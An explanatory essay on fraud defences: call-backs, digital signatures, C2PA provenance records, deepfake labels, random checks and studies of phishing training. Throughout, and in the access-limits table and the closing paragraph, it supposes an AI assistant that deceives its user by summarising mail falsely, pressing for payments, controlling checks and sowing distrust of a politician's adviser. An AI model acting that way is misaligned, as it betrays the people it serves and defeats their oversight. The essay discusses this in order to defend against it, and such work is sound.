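The second person should use a different phone and account to ask a different contact at the supplier. If the clerk's call-back has raised the probability to 91%, a second call-back that is equally good and independent raises it to 99.9%. If both numbers come from a contact list that the thief has altered, the probability stays at about 91%. Two employees who use the same AI assistant to find the numbers have a similar problem.

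### What a signature proves

The supplier creates a *digital signature* by using a secret number, the private key, to compute a code from a document. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the code fits the document. Changing a single digit of the document makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid code without the private key.

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed this exact document. It doesn't prove that the document is true. It doesn't even prove that the supplier signed it, because a thief may have stolen the supplier's private key or persuaded the clerk to accept the wrong public key. The supplier and the clerk need to exchange public keys before any dispute, preferably in person. Setting this up takes more effort than a phone call, but checking each document afterwards takes almost none.

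A fabricator who controls the clerk's computer can defeat a signature check by displaying a tick beside any document. Checking the signature on a second device helps if the clerk also reads the document there. Otherwise, the first computer could send the second device a genuine old invoice to check while showing the clerk a false one.

### Records of a file's origin

Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have used the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard to sign pictures, video and sound. A camera or program attaches a signed record, or *manifest*, of the file's origin and edits. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, stress that a valid record doesn't make the content true, and that trust in the record depends on trust in the signer. For example, a genuine photograph of a forged letter could carry a valid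 record.

Young and colleagues also think an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records, because its owner can tamper with it. They recommend building a protected area into the device's hardware and adding an invisible watermark, so that if someone removes the record, the watermark can lead back to it. They work for Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, and this gives their doubts some credibility.

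Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They analysed the standard independently and found that approved verification tools don't have to check whether a certificate has been cancelled. A photographer had shown that a Nikon camera would sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google phone, and a third tool displayed the false location without a warning.

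Some records come to fail verification without any attack. A signed image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Most of the faults they describe can be fixed, but even with better software, the record would still depend on its signer.

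A missing record is weak evidence of whether a picture is real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the records are optional, and that screenshots and most uploads remove them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which four social media platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signs of AI origin. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified had a platform's label. At that 33% rate, a missing label would multiply the odds that a picture is real by only about 1.5, assuming platforms never labelled real pictures by mistake.

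### Limits on the assistant

Call-backs and signatures lose much of their value if an AI assistant places the call or reports the result. The clerk can prevent this by limiting what the assistant can access, though each limit removes only some of the assistant's power.

| Limit | What the assistant can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate bank account login that it doesn't have | Make or approve a payment | Persuade the clerk to make one |
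| Read-only access to the mailbox | Send, alter or delete messages | Summarise them falsely, and learn secret words and doubts |
| A log of its actions held by another party | Erase the evidence of what it did | Deceive the clerk before anyone reads the log |
| A phone and a paper list of numbers that it can't read or write | Answer as the supplier, or see the check coming | Persuade the clerk that no check is necessary |

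The mail provider or the bank has to enforce these limits, because an assistant's promise not to send messages is no more reliable than its other statements. The mail provider must also keep the log of what the assistant opened and sent, because a log written by the assistant would be another channel it controls.

An assistant with read-only access still controls the summary, so the clerk should open the original of any message that matters. These limits also make an assistant much less useful, since one that can't send messages can't arrange a delivery. A reasonable compromise is to let it handle routine correspondence but deny it access to payments, contact details and the verification phone. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much such limits reduce successful deception.

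### Checks a fabricator can't prepare for

A fabricator who knows how someone will check can concentrate on that route. Suppose the clerk has long known five people at the supplier, and the thief can intercept calls to any two of them. If the clerk always calls the same person, the thief only has to intercept that person's calls. If the clerk picks one person at random, the thief succeeds 40% of the time. If the clerk picks two at random, the thief has to intercept both calls and succeeds only 10% of the time.

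The choice has to be random and hidden. People who try to choose at random often fall back on habits, and an assistant may have observed those habits for months, so rolling a die is better. Asking the assistant to choose would give it control of the check. The clerk can also vary the question, for example by asking about something a delivery driver said in the yard that nobody wrote down.

Random checks work best against repeated lies. If the clerk thoroughly checks one in ten small payments, chosen at random afterwards, a fabricator who lies about 20 of them has an 88% chance of being caught. A single lie has only a 10% chance of discovery, so every payment large enough to do serious damage needs a check.

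### An urgent request by email, text and video

CFO Dive (2026) describes a fraud reported by Resilience, a cyber risk firm. A finance chief joined a Microsoft Teams call with what sounded like the chief executive and an outside lawyer, who wanted money for an urgent acquisition. The finance chief authorised the transfer, but the voices were AI clones. The firm recovered the money through the bank. Resilience said that calling the chief executive on a known number could have prevented the fraud.

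Now suppose the clerk gets an email from the managing director asking for a large payment to a supplier's new account today. A text message repeats the request, and then the director appears on a video call and asks the clerk to keep it quiet. The clerk could proceed as follows:

1. **Treat the three messages as one report.** A fabricator who can send the email may well be able to arrange the text and the call.
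2. **End the call without agreeing to anything.** *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites research showing that live conversation makes people more likely to comply, and that people under time pressure rely on shortcuts instead of checking.
3. **Find the director by a route the request didn't supply.** Walking to the director's office is best. Otherwise, the clerk should call a number from an old paper record, using a phone the assistant can't control.
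4. **Check the supplier separately.** The director may be genuine but deceived about the account. The clerk should call a long-standing contact there and ask for the new account number without reading it out.
5. **Ask a colleague to repeat the check for a large sum.** The colleague should choose a different contact at random and use a different phone.
6. **Wait if nobody answers.** The request for secrecy is no reason to skip a step, since the fraudsters who imitated chief executives relied on it.
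7. **If the money has already gone, call the bank at once.** FBI IC3 (2024) also asks victims to report the loss as soon as possible, because it may be able to help freeze the funds.

The procedure can still fail if the supplier's contact is dishonest or the thief controls several old phone numbers. It also has to be quick enough for people to use. The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* warns that many controls are designed for attacks that take hours or days, while a faked live call can be over in minutes. A bank or employer can help by delaying the first payment to any new account.

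According to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026), some policies require staff to confirm new bank details with a separate call or email, and a firm that doesn't may lose its cover. A call is the stronger check because a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox can answer any email sent to it. In AFP's survey, 39% of organisations had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

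### Have these safeguards reduced fraud?

No study seems to have measured how much call-back rules reduce fraud. In AFP's survey, 63% rated call-backs very effective and nobody rated them ineffective, but these are the opinions of people who use them. Because 94% of organisations reported having the rule, few without it are left for comparison, and the accounts team that called the thief's number might also have reported having it. A better test would be to send simulated payment requests to randomly chosen offices with and without a strict procedure, and count how many paid.

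Researchers have tested training in this way, though they measured clicks on suspicious links rather than payments. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a California healthcare organisation through ten simulated email attacks. Training shown to people who clicked reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and recent annual training made no clear difference. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

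*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger effect, a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of continuous training. Falls over time are hard to interpret unless the fake emails stay equally convincing. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, some fake emails fooled 1% or 2% of people and others fooled more than 30%.

The content of the training may matter more than the amount. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page that followed made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Pages that clearly asked people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this effect, while pages that pointed out the clues in the email slightly increased it. This is some reason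 to teach the clerk one definite action, such as calling the number on file, instead of a list of warning signs.

Labels on AI-generated images have a small measured benefit and some side effects. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts with true or false claims. When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, people rejected it 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But those who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, though it described only the picture.

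Labels that vouch for a recording may not help either. Some of Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners saw a note that the audio came from a trusted source. The note had no overall effect on their accuracy, but they spent about half a minute less on each recording.

### The cost of checking everything

A clerk who makes 2,000 payments a year and spends ten minutes checking each would need about eight working weeks. If only 40 of those payments involve new or changed bank details, checking just those takes less than seven hours and provides most of the protection, because a thief has to get the money into a new account.

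General suspicion takes less time than calling back but blocks more genuine requests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests to change bank details are false. A suspicious clerk who rejects nine-tenths of the false requests and a fifth of the genuine ones stops 9 frauds and turns away 198 honest suppliers. A clerk who calls back, using the earlier figures for a good call-back, stops nearly all 10 frauds and fails to get an answer from about 50 honest suppliers, most of whom would confirm on a second call.

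People may already have become more suspicious of phone calls. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) found that fraudulent calls succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for fraudulent emails, and that distrust was the most common reason for refusing. That distrust could also make someone hang up on a bank that has noticed a real theft. Hanging up does little harm if the person then calls the bank, which is the advice Hurley (2026) reports, but they could lose money if they do nothing.

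Fabricators can also exploit distrust. Young and colleagues describe *reversal attacks*, which make a real recording look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. Someone caught on a genuine video can claim that AI made it, and people who have learned to doubt every video may believe the claim. An assistant who wants to turn a politician against her adviser can use the same tactic. If the adviser sends a message denying the accusations, the assistant can suggest that the message is fake. The politician can find out by walking down the corridor and asking him.
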